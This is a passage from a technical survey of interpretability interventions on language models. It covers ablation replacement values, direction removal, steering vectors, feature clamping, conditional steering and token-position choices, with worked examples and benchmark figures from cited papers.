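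A resampled value is realistic for a single activation, but the rest of the model still holds information about the original prompt, so the combination can be unrealistic. Li and Janson ablated heads and MLPs one at a time on the John and Mary task. They compared the standard methods with optimal ablation, which substitutes the constant that minimizes the loss. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation. Resampling did less damage than zero ablation but more than mean ablation. Most of the damage from resampling was spoofing, in which the inserted value misleads the rest of the model, since the optimal constant carried no more information about the prompt and did far less damage.

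*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Accuracy on language tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points when the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for those tasks were overwritten with values from counterfactual prompts, but by only 6.2 points when they were overwritten with means. The paper attributes the difference to counterfactual values pushing the model towards the wrong answer. Its main conclusion held with either method, because accuracy on other kinds of task always fell by less than a point.

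Other evidence also suggests that donor values aren't automatically safe. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edit, including patching, often produce activations outside the model's natural distribution. These activations can be harmless or misleading, depending on how the network responds to them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) built test cases in which the misleading edits are known, and used them to score methods for detecting such edits.

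Resampling is therefore better for testing whether information matters than for measuring how much. If the model performs as well with random donors, it probably didn't need the information. A large drop in performance reflects both the loss of the right information and the effect of the wrong information. Even a good score can mislead when the donors are separate. In the two-head example, separate donors halve the variance of the sum, from 4 to 2. Redwood Research points out that removing this variance can make a wrong hypothesis look better if the variance was harming the model. One of the post's authors later commented that the method had mainly contributed negative results about interpretability, which led the group to abandon that work within months.

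### How the choice changes conclusions about circuits

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the circuit that had scored 87%. Random donors gave lower scores than means, and averaging over more prompts raised the score. Ablating the connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. The paper concludes that such scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

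The same paper gives a case in which two ablations correctly identify different circuits. It uses a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential. Three automatic search methods that rely on resampling could all recover the circuit perfectly when the reference answer came from resampling, but they failed to recover the whole circuit when it came from zero ablation. Before choosing between the two ablations, a researcher has to decide whether working out the position is part of the task.

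Li and Janson found that the choice of replacement value can also change whether a circuit looks good. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, an automatic search found circuits for the John and Mary task that were smaller than the hand-built one and had 84% to 85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Much of the hand-built circuit's apparent weakness came from the replacement values used outside it.

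They also replaced the noise in causal tracing with a learned constant to look for the attention layers in GPT-2 XL that help recall a fact. The peak effect of restoring five neighbouring layers at the last token rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while the average effect in a group of middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. With the constant, they could locate more precisely where the model retrieves the fact.

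A user can upload an optimal constant as easily as a mean, but learning it is harder. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which requires a backward pass through the model after the edit. In a search for circuits, the best constants also change with each candidate. Mueller and colleagues found optimal ablation too slow for their larger models, so they used an approximation where they could.

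Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares mean, counterfactual and optimal ablation, which uses learned constants, as ways of finding circuits. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, a perfect circuit would have an error of 0, and random circuits had an error of 0.75. One gradient-based search had an error of 0.03 with counterfactual donors, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with learned constants. But the benchmark also used counterfactual donors to score the circuits, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this favours circuits found the same way. The order changed in a model trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the answer directly. Means scored 0.78, learned constants 0.77 and counterfactual donors 0.73, with 1 as a perfect score. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later repeated the benchmark with zero ablation for both training and scoring, and gradient-based methods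 that had done well with counterfactual donors lost much of their lead.

Zero and mean ablation agree more closely in many recent models. Li and Subramani ablated circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school maths problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means.

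*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) offers a likely reason. In five of the models it tested, average activations were very close to zero, so zero and mean ablation wrote almost the same values and their effects correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero, and its correlation was 0.541. Much of the older evidence that ablation results are unstable comes from GPT-2 small, and may exaggerate the difference between zeros and means in newer models. Resampling may still give different results. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the drop with counterfactual values was three times the drop with means.

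Some apparent disagreements between ablation methods are only differences in statistical power. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reported a result that was significant under resampling but not under zero or mean ablation. When the methods were compared directly, no difference between them survived correction for multiple tests. Zero ablation had reduced the circuits' accuracy so far that there was little left to measure.

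### Removing a single direction

Overwriting a whole activation removes everything it carries. To remove one property, such as whether a review is positive or negative, researchers find a direction d in the activations that tracks the property and subtract only the part of the activation that lies along it. If d has length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · d)d

where h is the current activation and h · d measures how far it extends along d. Take d = (0.6, 0.8). For a token with h = (5, 5), h · d is 7, so the edit subtracts (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). For a token with h = (10, 0), h · d is 6, so it subtracts (3.6, 4.8) and leaves (6.4, −4.8). Both results have nothing left along d.

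The amount to subtract differs for each token, so the server must calculate it during the run or pause while the user does. Pausing is impractical for an experiment like the one in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which removes the same direction at all 80 layers of a model because later layers could otherwise write it back in. With a network delay of 0.1 seconds per layer, pausing would add 8 seconds to every forward pass. Recording all 80 activations in advance wouldn't help, since removing the direction at one layer changes the activations at the next. If the server does the calculation, the request needs only the direction, the sites and the name of the operation.

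This edit is a zero ablation of one direction, so it has the same weakness. Suppose positive reviews score about 8 along d and negative ones about 4. Setting the score to zero makes every review look more negative than any real one. Setting it to the average score m avoids this:

h′ = h − (h · d − m)d

With m = 6, every review looks neutral. Li and Janson use a mean-centred projection of this kind in their own tests.

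Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, asked a model to classify film reviews without giving it examples. Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Removing it only at commas, where the model had apparently stored a summary of the preceding text, caused nearly half of that loss. This test requires an interface that lets the user restrict the edit to certain tokens. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on a similar task by 37.2 percentage points. Removing random directions of equal size lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points in the three models tested.

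Some experiments remove several directions at once. If the directions are not perpendicular, removing them one after another can restore part of one already removed. Converting them first into perpendicular directions that span the same space prevents this. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) removes a whole space of emotion directions and, in one test, scales the removal for each example to match the size of a random removal. This requires an interface that accepts a different strength for each example.

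An edit can cause a large drop in accuracy without erasing the property. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), removing a probe's direction hurt accuracy more than removing any of 200 random directions along which the activations varied about as much, but the target information was still present in the activations afterward.

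## Steering: adding to, clamping or conditionally changing an activation

The basic steering edit adds a fixed vector to an activation to make a behaviour more likely, such as a cheerful tone or a mention of coffee:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α moves h in the direction opposite to v. The request must specify only the site, v and α.

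Researchers usually build v from contrasting prompts. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for doing this. Activation Addition (Turner and colleagues, 2023) takes the difference between the activations on two opposing prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition (Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) averages such differences over many examples, which gives a more stable direction. Suppose two cheerful prompts give the activations (6, 2) and (5, 4), and their gloomy counterparts give (2, 3) and (3, 1). The differences are (4, −1) and (2, 3), so v is their mean, (3, 1). This calculation needs only read access to the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traces the averaging idea back to 2016, when researchers used it to change visual attributes in generated images.

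### Choosing the strength

The same α can be far too strong in one model and have almost no effect in another. Most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, so the next layer responds mainly to the stream's direction. How far an edit turns that direction depends on the size of αv relative to h. In the table below, v has length 1 and is perpendicular to h.

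| Length of h | α | Added length relative to h | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 11° |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 1° |
| 50 | 100 | 200% | 63° |
| 500 | 100 | 20% | 11° |

Published steering strengths vary widely. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests values up to 5,000 in either direction on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations are smaller at the edited layer. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) aims for an edit about 15% as long as the activation, which gives an α of about 20 in a model with 8 billion parameters and 26 in one with 3 billion. To adapt these numbers to another model, a user needs to know the length of v and of the activations at the chosen site. An interface that lets users add to activations but not read them should therefore at least report the typical length of h at that site.

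Alternatively, the server can measure the length itself. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the edit

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where ‖h‖ is the length of the current activation and v has length 1. An α of 0.2 now means a 20% edit at every layer and in every model. But, as when removing a direction, the server has to calculate the amount for each token during the run.

The user still has to find out how strong an edit can be before the output suffers. In AxBench's tests, raising the strength made every method worse at following the user's instruction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the usual choice of α largely heuristic. It recommends first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, for example by no longer relating to the prompt, and then searching lower strengths for the one that brings out the concept most without too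 much loss of quality.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search for the steering strength α. It starts with the range from 0 to 10, tests the midpoint, and keeps the upper half if the text is more coherent than required or the lower half if it isn't. Ten halvings narrow the range to below 0.01, and each requires generating and scoring a new set of texts. A fixed list of strengths is easier to test in parallel, provided the interface allows a different α for each prompt in a batch. With either method, tuning and final testing should use different prompts. *Playing Devil's Advocate* splits its questions in half for this reason.

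### Turning an activation without lengthening it

Addition usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Take h = (30, 40), which has length 50, and v = (0.8, −0.6). With α = 50, addition gives (70, 10), which has length 71. To restore the original length, the server can rescale the result:

h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

This gives (49.5, 7.1). The next layer normalises its input, so its output is nearly the same either way. But adding that output to a stream of length 50 instead of 71 changes the stream's direction more.

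No fixed vector can produce this edit, because the change depends on the activation. The total change is (19.5, −32.9) for the activation above, but (44.7, −27.6) for another token with h = (0, 50). This calculation therefore also has to happen on the server.

Other methods specify the rotation directly. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares addition with SLERP, which moves the activation along a sphere towards the target direction, and with Angular Steering, which rotates it within a fixed plane to a chosen angle. Strength is a coefficient for addition, a target cosine similarity for SLERP (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) and an angle for Angular Steering, so a request must name the operation as well as the strength.

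Adding a steering vector scaled by α = 0 leaves the activation unchanged. But *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out that setting a target cosine similarity of zero still changes the activation, because it makes the activation perpendicular to the steering vector. The server has to skip such an edit to switch it off.

### Clamping a feature

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder holds a direction for each feature. Clamping sets one feature to a chosen value, whatever its value was before. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this in four steps:

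1. Encode the activation h to get the feature values z.
2. Decode z to get a reconstruction ĥ, and save the error e = h − ĥ.
3. Set feature f to the chosen value α and leave the others as they are.
4. Decode the changed values and add e.

Suppose h = (5, 3), the reconstruction is (4.6, 2.9) and the error is (0.4, 0.1). Feature f has the value 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Clamping it to 10 adds 8 × (0.6, 0.8) to the reconstruction, giving (9.4, 9.3). Adding the error back gives (9.8, 9.4). Leaving out the error would delete the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, even if the feature already had the value 10.

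The reconstruction cancels out of these steps, which leaves

h′ = h + (α − z_f) d_f

where z_f is the feature's current value and d_f is its direction. Clamping is therefore an addition whose strength depends on the activation.

This means the server needs much less memory to support the edit. An autoencoder with 131,000 features for Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream is 3,584 numbers wide, takes up about 1.9 GB at two bytes per number. In many autoencoders, including the ones Jørgensen and Hansen used, a feature's value depends only on its own encoder vector, bias and threshold. To clamp one feature, the server needs little more than that vector and the feature's direction, about 14 kB in all. But Wu and colleagues note that some autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the most active features, so the server needs the whole encoder to tell whether a given feature is among them.

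### Steering only when a condition holds

An ordinary steering vector affects every prompt. A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests, for example, also makes it refuse to name two countries that use the euro. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a condition vector c, which they use to recognise a type of prompt:

h′ = h + gαv, where g = 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise

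The score s is the cosine similarity between the activation at an earlier layer and its projection onto c. The projection lies along c, so s is the absolute value of the cosine between the activation and c. If the activation is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), then s = 0.6, and steering would turn on with a threshold θ of 0.5. Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection to make the scores more predictable.

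A search over the training prompts determines the layer, the threshold and whether the score s must be above or below it. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the check happens at layer 7 and succeeds when s is below 0.048. The steering then applies at later layers in the same pass, with a separate vector for each layer, and continues for the rest of the generated text.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

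| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The condition separated the two kinds of prompt well, but the test was fairly close to the training data because the researchers generated their harmful training prompts from the same 45 categories of harm that the benchmark uses.

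To support this edit, a server must store the result of the layer 7 check until the pass reaches the later layers, and then keep it for every following token. It must also store a separate result for each request. Without this feature, a user could read layer 7 in one request and send a second, steered request if the condition held. This would process the prompt twice and miss a condition that first became true in the generated text. Lee and colleagues also combine conditions, such as "hate speech or legal advice", and the best layer to check can differ between conditions.

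A condition can also adjust the strength gradually. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens the edit when the activation already points towards the desired behaviour, and turns it off for a prompt that looks more unusual than any in a stored reference set. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes two rules that recalculate the strength as the model writes. One uses a probe's score, and the other compares the next-token probabilities with and without strong steering, so the server has to compute both versions at every step.

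### Edits that a network computes for each token

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace the steering vector with a small trained network. Their method, FLAS (Flow-based Activation Steering), takes a written description of a concept, such as "phrases indicating time indicators or duration", and moves each token's activation in several steps:

h(k+1) = h(k) + (T/N) u(h(k), kT/N, c)

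The network u calculates the next movement from the current activations, the progress so far and the description c. T sets the strength, and N is the number of steps, usually three.

The amount FLAS adds to a token depends on the token's starting activation. In a toy version with one number per token, suppose u = (10 − h)/2, T = 2 and N = 2. A token that starts at 0 moves to 5 and then to 7.5, so the edit adds 7.5. A token that starts at 8 moves to 9 and then to 9.5, so the edit adds 1.5. If u always returned the same vector, FLAS would reduce to ordinary addition with α = T.

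In a trained FLAS model, the changes at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.294, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. So the network treats tokens differently, although this doesn't prove that it has to. Tests of simpler versions are more informative, and they showed that taking several steps mattered more than letting the network exchange information between tokens. On a benchmark where the full method scored 1.015, a version with one step scored 0.837 and a version without that exchange scored 0.969.

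This edit is far harder to support than any of the others because the server has to run a user-supplied network in the middle of the forward pass. For Gemma-2-9B, that network has 255 million parameters, or about 510 MB at two bytes each, compared with 7.2 kB for a steering vector. The network also uses information from earlier tokens, which the server must store or recompute. Generation took 1.39 times as long as without the edit on Gemma-2-9B, and 1.52 times as long on Gemma-2-2B. Adding a fixed vector had almost no effect on speed.

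HyperSteer, an earlier method that Jin and colleagues use for comparison, also starts from a written description, but its network produces a single vector. A user could run that network elsewhere and upload the vector to any interface that supports addition.

### How well steering works

AxBench compares steering with prompting on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the model answers ten general instructions while steering or prompting is used to work the concept into the answers. Another language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them gives 0. AxBench tests each steering method at 14 strengths on half of the instructions, then uses the best strength on the other half.

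| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting, with instructions written by GPT-4o-mini | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained both to detect and to produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means, added | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, added | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction, added | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, clamped | 0.088 |

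The probe is another case of information that is easy to read but hard to use. It scored 0.940 on AxBench's detection task (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), about as well as any method, but was nearly useless as a steering vector.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor automatic labels for their features. They matched features to the tags users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and chose a strength for each feature. With tags from several of the forums, clamping came close to AxBench's score for LoRA. Part of the improvement probably came from the concepts being simpler, since prompting also did better with the new labels. Prompting still scored higher than clamping, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in products.

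FLAS was the first trained steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. These are the scores on concepts that FLAS had not seen in training:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

FLAS used the same strength for every concept, while AxBench had tuned the older steering methods for each one. FLAS leads prompting by a wide margin on the smaller model, but by only 0.022 on the larger one. That is close to a tie, since Jin and colleagues estimate that choosing a different 100 test concepts could shift a score by about 0.038 on the smaller model. They also took the prompting scores from earlier papers, which may have used different concepts. Prompting improved much more than FLAS between the two models, and it could well be ahead again on today's far larger ones.

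Some kinds of control don't require access to activations. An and colleagues raise the logits of words typical of a target style, choosing only among words to which the model already assigns high probability. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text matched the requested reading level 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for prompting. But this was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, which puts prompting at a disadvantage. The method suits properties that show in individual word choices, such as politeness, better than a behaviour like giving wrong answers.

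Simple steering vectors may also be able to work better than AxBench suggests, because their success depends heavily on which activations they come from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets, including mentioning dogs, sounding angry and giving nonsensical answers. For each target, they took activations from 16 source texts, turned them into vectors by several standard methods, and added the vectors while the model answered unrelated questions. An answer counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The table gives the average success rate for each source.

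| Source text | Activation at the final token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and an answer that shows it | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source contained no example of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, and that text in which the behaviour has already appeared is a weaker source. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, averaging over a prompt and answer worked slightly better. These rates are optimistic because they come from the best layers and strength for each source. When the researchers chose those settings on separate questions, vectors from the end of a prompt still outperformed averages over answers by 20 to 29 percentage points.

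They then improved the source further. To steer towards dogs, they used a prompt with an instruction, three examples, a question and an unfinished answer, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They took its final activation and subtracted the one from the question and unfinished answer alone. This removes the part of the activation related to how the model would have continued anyway. For vectors built by averaging, success across the three models rose from between 0.35 and 0.60 with ordinary contrasting prompts to between 0.55 and 0.86.

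AxBench's difference-in-means vectors average over all the tokens of texts that already contain the concept, which is close to the weakest source in this comparison. Ye and colleagues used their own tasks, so their success rates can't be compared with AxBench's prompting scores. Applying their better vectors requires nothing more from the server than applying the old ones. To build them, though, the user needs the activation at one chosen token, which an interface that returns only an average over the whole text can't provide.

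## Choosing which tokens to edit

An edit at the right layer can still fail if it lands on the wrong token. A position-specific edit changes the activation only at a chosen set of positions P:

h′(l, i) = edit(h(l, i)) if i is in P, and h(l, i) otherwise

Here "edit" means any operation, such as overwriting or adding. The user has to describe P so that it picks out the intended tokens in every prompt.

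### Four ways to name a position

| Name | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute index | Position 5 | The text before the token changes length |
| Index from the end | −1, the final token | The text after the token changes length |
| Matched text span | The tokens that spell "Colosseum" | The text occurs twice, or not at all |
| Role | The last token of the subject | Someone labels a prompt wrongly |

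A search for "John" in "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" finds two tokens with different roles. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore used five hand-labelled roles, including the two mentions of the repeated name and the final token.

Roles matter most when prompts differ in length. Suppose a researcher patches from "The war lasted from" into "The Black Plague lasted from", and each word is one token:

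| Index | Source prompt | Destination prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The | The |
| 1 | **war** | Black |
| 2 | lasted | **Plague** |
| 3 | from | lasted |
| 4 | | from |

The last token of the subject is at index 1 in the source and index 2 in the destination, so the request must specify a separate position for each run. Copying index 2 to index 2 writes the source vector for "lasted" over "Plague" in the destination. Copying index 1 to index 1 moves the right vector, but writes it over "Black" and leaves "Plague" unchanged. If the output then barely changes, the researcher may wrongly conclude that this layer holds nothing important about the subject.

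Counting from the end would also work here, because "war" and "Plague" are both at −3. It would fail if the destination read "The Black Plague dragged on from", where −3 is "dragged".

Aligning tokens by role can still leave two problems. The patch does not change "Black", so attention can still carry part of the old subject from it to later tokens. The copied vector may also contain information about its old position, because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding. Many newer models instead encode position in the queries and keys inside attention. In those models, a copied residual stream vector gets its new position, but a key copied after that encoding keeps its old one. Prompts with equal token counts avoid these problems, which is one reason patching experiments often use them.

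### Tokenisation, templates and padding

Models can split the same text into different tokens, so a token position chosen for one model may have no equivalent in another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. GPT-2 splits a year into two pairs of digits, so the last two digits are a single token, but Llama-3 splits it into three digits and then one, so no token contains just the last two. The prompt also stops after the first two digits, where Llama-3 would never normally split a year. GPT-2 small got every prompt right, while Llama-3-8B got none right because it produced spaces instead of digits.

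Many tokenisers add a special token at the start of the text. If one tool adds it and another doesn't, every absolute index is off by one. Editing "all tokens" includes this token unless the user excludes it.

Chat models wrap the user's text in a template, whose extra tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The prompt usually ends with a template token, so "the last token" could mean that one or the last token the user wrote. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the number of template tokens varies between models, which can change the best position for extracting a steering vector. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) identifies template tokens independently of the prompt's length, using fixed indices from the start for tokens before the user's text and negative offsets for tokens after it.

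When prompts of different lengths run together, software often pads the shorter ones on the left so that they all end at the same index. In a batch padded to 20 tokens, the token at index 3 of a 12-token prompt moves to index 11, while index −1 still refers to the prompt's final token. Padding on the right keeps the original indices, but index −1 then refers to a padding token in the shorter prompts. An interface can expose most edits to the wrong token by returning the text of the tokens it edited.

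The final token can be a poor choice even when it is located correctly. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results from vectors averaged over whole texts than from the last token, which was sensitive to punctuation. Ye and colleagues, however, found that the final token of a prompt was the best source for most of their steering vectors. These results are consistent if the language of a text is represented at all its tokens, while the model's upcoming behavior is represented mainly at the end.

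### What averaging over positions hides

Automatic searches for circuits often give each connection between components one score for the whole prompt, by adding up its scores at every position. Three invented connections show what can go wrong:

| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −98 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
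| C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 12 |

A has by far the largest effects, but they cancel, so A ranks last when the effects are summed. C ranks first even though none of its individual effects is large.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. When they ranked connections with and without cancellation between positions, 17.1% of the top 1% differed. When they used the same method on different subsets of the data, only 3.9% differed. In the corresponding test for connections like C, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

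Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), uses gradients to estimate a separate score for each connection at each position. It also scores the links that attention makes between positions. To do this, it recalculates a head's output with one query, key or value replaced, and multiplies the change by the gradient of the model's answer score with respect to that output.

Haklay and colleagues combine scores from prompts of different lengths by using a schema, which divides every prompt into the same series of labelled spans. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages the totals over prompts, so positive and negative effects can still cancel inside a long span.

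Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the schemas and applied them to the prompts. When it also received hints about which tokens most affected the model's answer, it produced usable labels for 93.7% to 100% of prompts. These figures are from the best of three runs, and one of the other runs reached only 58.7%. Without the hints, the schema for the year task put all four digits of the starting year in one span. The schema written with hints separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human-designed schema did.

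The researchers tested the resulting circuits on the John and Mary task, the year task and a task about gender bias in interpreting pronouns, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. Position-aware circuits reproduced the full model's top prediction well at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. On the year task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections for similar accuracy. Part of this difference comes from how the study counts size, because a circuit that ignores position must include a connection at every token, even if the connection matters at only one.

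A schema also requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order. Prompts in which John gives Mary something needed separate schemas for the openings "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary", because the order of the names determines which can influence the other. Putting both names in one span would have avoided the need for two schemas, but it would have mixed up the two roles the task depends on.

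Testing one of these attention links on its own requires an edit as selective as path patching. To test only the link from position 3 to position 7, the interface must use a head's new value vector for position 3 when computing the head's output at position 7, and the old vector at every other position that attends to position 3.

### Steering one token, the prompt or everything

A steering vector can go on a single prompt token, on the whole prompt, or on every token, including those the model generates later. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several choices on ten AxBench concepts, training a separate vector and strength for each choice. The prompts averaged 13 to 21 tokens, depending on the model. In the table, the first number is the overall score and the second is the score for expressing the concept, both out of 2.

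| Tokens steered | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and generated text | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First 4 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last 4 | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First 2 and last 2 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |

Steering the whole prompt expressed the concept most strongly but scored lowest overall, because the answers got worse in other ways. Steering four tokens, split between the start and end of the prompt, scored best overall in all three models. These are the best results from a search over training settings, so they are somewhat optimistic. In a larger test with 100 to 500 concepts per model, steering a few prompt tokens still scored higher than steering everything, though only by 0.905 to 0.886 on Gemma-2-9B.

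The difference was much larger on school maths problems. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97.0% without steering, 78.2% with a few prompt tokens steered and 6.6% with every token steered. Its steering score was also higher with the few-token edit, 1.04 against 0.75, so weaker steering doesn't explain the better maths. It may do so on Gemma-2-9B, where the few-token edit raised accuracy from 8.6% to 68.4% but lowered the steering score from 0.64 to 0.49, compared with steering every token. These prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and four edited tokens seem to have less influence over a long prompt in a smaller model. Asking for the concept in the prompt did better than either kind of steering on both measures, in all three models.

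A vector that works at one set of tokens may not work at another. Bao and colleagues found that the best direction for editing all tokens differs from the best direction for editing a few prompt tokens. Reusing an all-token vector at only a few prompt tokens would also require choosing a new strength. Comparing choices of tokens using the same vector and strength would mostly measure how poorly that vector and strength suited each choice.

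There is also a theoretical argument against editing more tokens than necessary. *One Token Can Be Enough* studies when steering can reproduce the effect of extra prompt text on attention. The match can remain exact under some changes in the model's representation of the input, but each additional steered token can further restrict which changes are allowed. Adding the same vector at more positions therefore doesn't necessarily make its effect more reliable.

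The best position may also depend on the task. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems in several languages. Steering the worked examples in the prompt gave the highest average accuracy, but the best position varied by language.

Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, steer only the final prompt token, after the last layer. On three multilingual benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of Gemma-3-12B by 11.28, 4.11 and 7.84 percentage points. They didn't compare other positions, but after the last layer, editing an earlier token can't affect the answer. Two of the benchmarks have only two possible answers, and a fixed vector added after the last layer shifts the balance between them in the same way for every question in a language. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a bias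 towards one answer label.

### How position affects the cost

Because information flows only forwards, an edit at the final token leaves the keys and values of every earlier token unchanged. A researcher can compute them once and reuse them for every edit at that token. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens and the researcher wants to try 1,000 edits:

| Position of the edits | Tokens processed without reuse | Tokens processed with reuse |
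|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (final) | 10 million | 11,000 |
| 100 | 10 million | 9.9 million |

Reuse saves less time than the token count suggests, because the final token must still attend to all the stored keys and values. Running many edited copies of that token in one batch makes better use of the hardware. A sweep over every position saves much less, because most of its edits fall earlier in the prompt and leave more tokens to recompute. For a 15-token prompt, patching each position in turn at one layer requires processing 15 + 14 + … + 1 = 120 tokens with reuse and 225 without.

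In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use this shortcut to find attention heads that respond to the balance of evidence in a prompt. Their prompts contain 200 Bs and Cs in varying proportions, and they measure how the proportion changes the model's preference between two answer words. They edit heads only at the final token, either zeroing them or overwriting them with means from prompts with the opposite balance. In Pythia-410M, zeroing 1 to 12 selected heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols.

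The search needs a great many edited runs. For each ordering, it tests 192 heads individually, keeps the best 48, and then builds a set of up to 12 by trying every remaining head at each step. It tests about 700 candidate sets this way, zeroing each one and patching it in both directions on many prompts.

In the experiments that use the shortcut, the software stores the keys and values for most of the prompt and recomputes only the last 1, 8, 32 or 64 tokens. Each edited run gets its own copy of the cache, so one edit can't affect another. Reusing stored values can slightly change the rounding of later calculations, which matters when the measured effect is small. The software therefore compares samples with full runs, switches to full runs if an answer score differs by more than 0.002, and recomputes every head set it selects.

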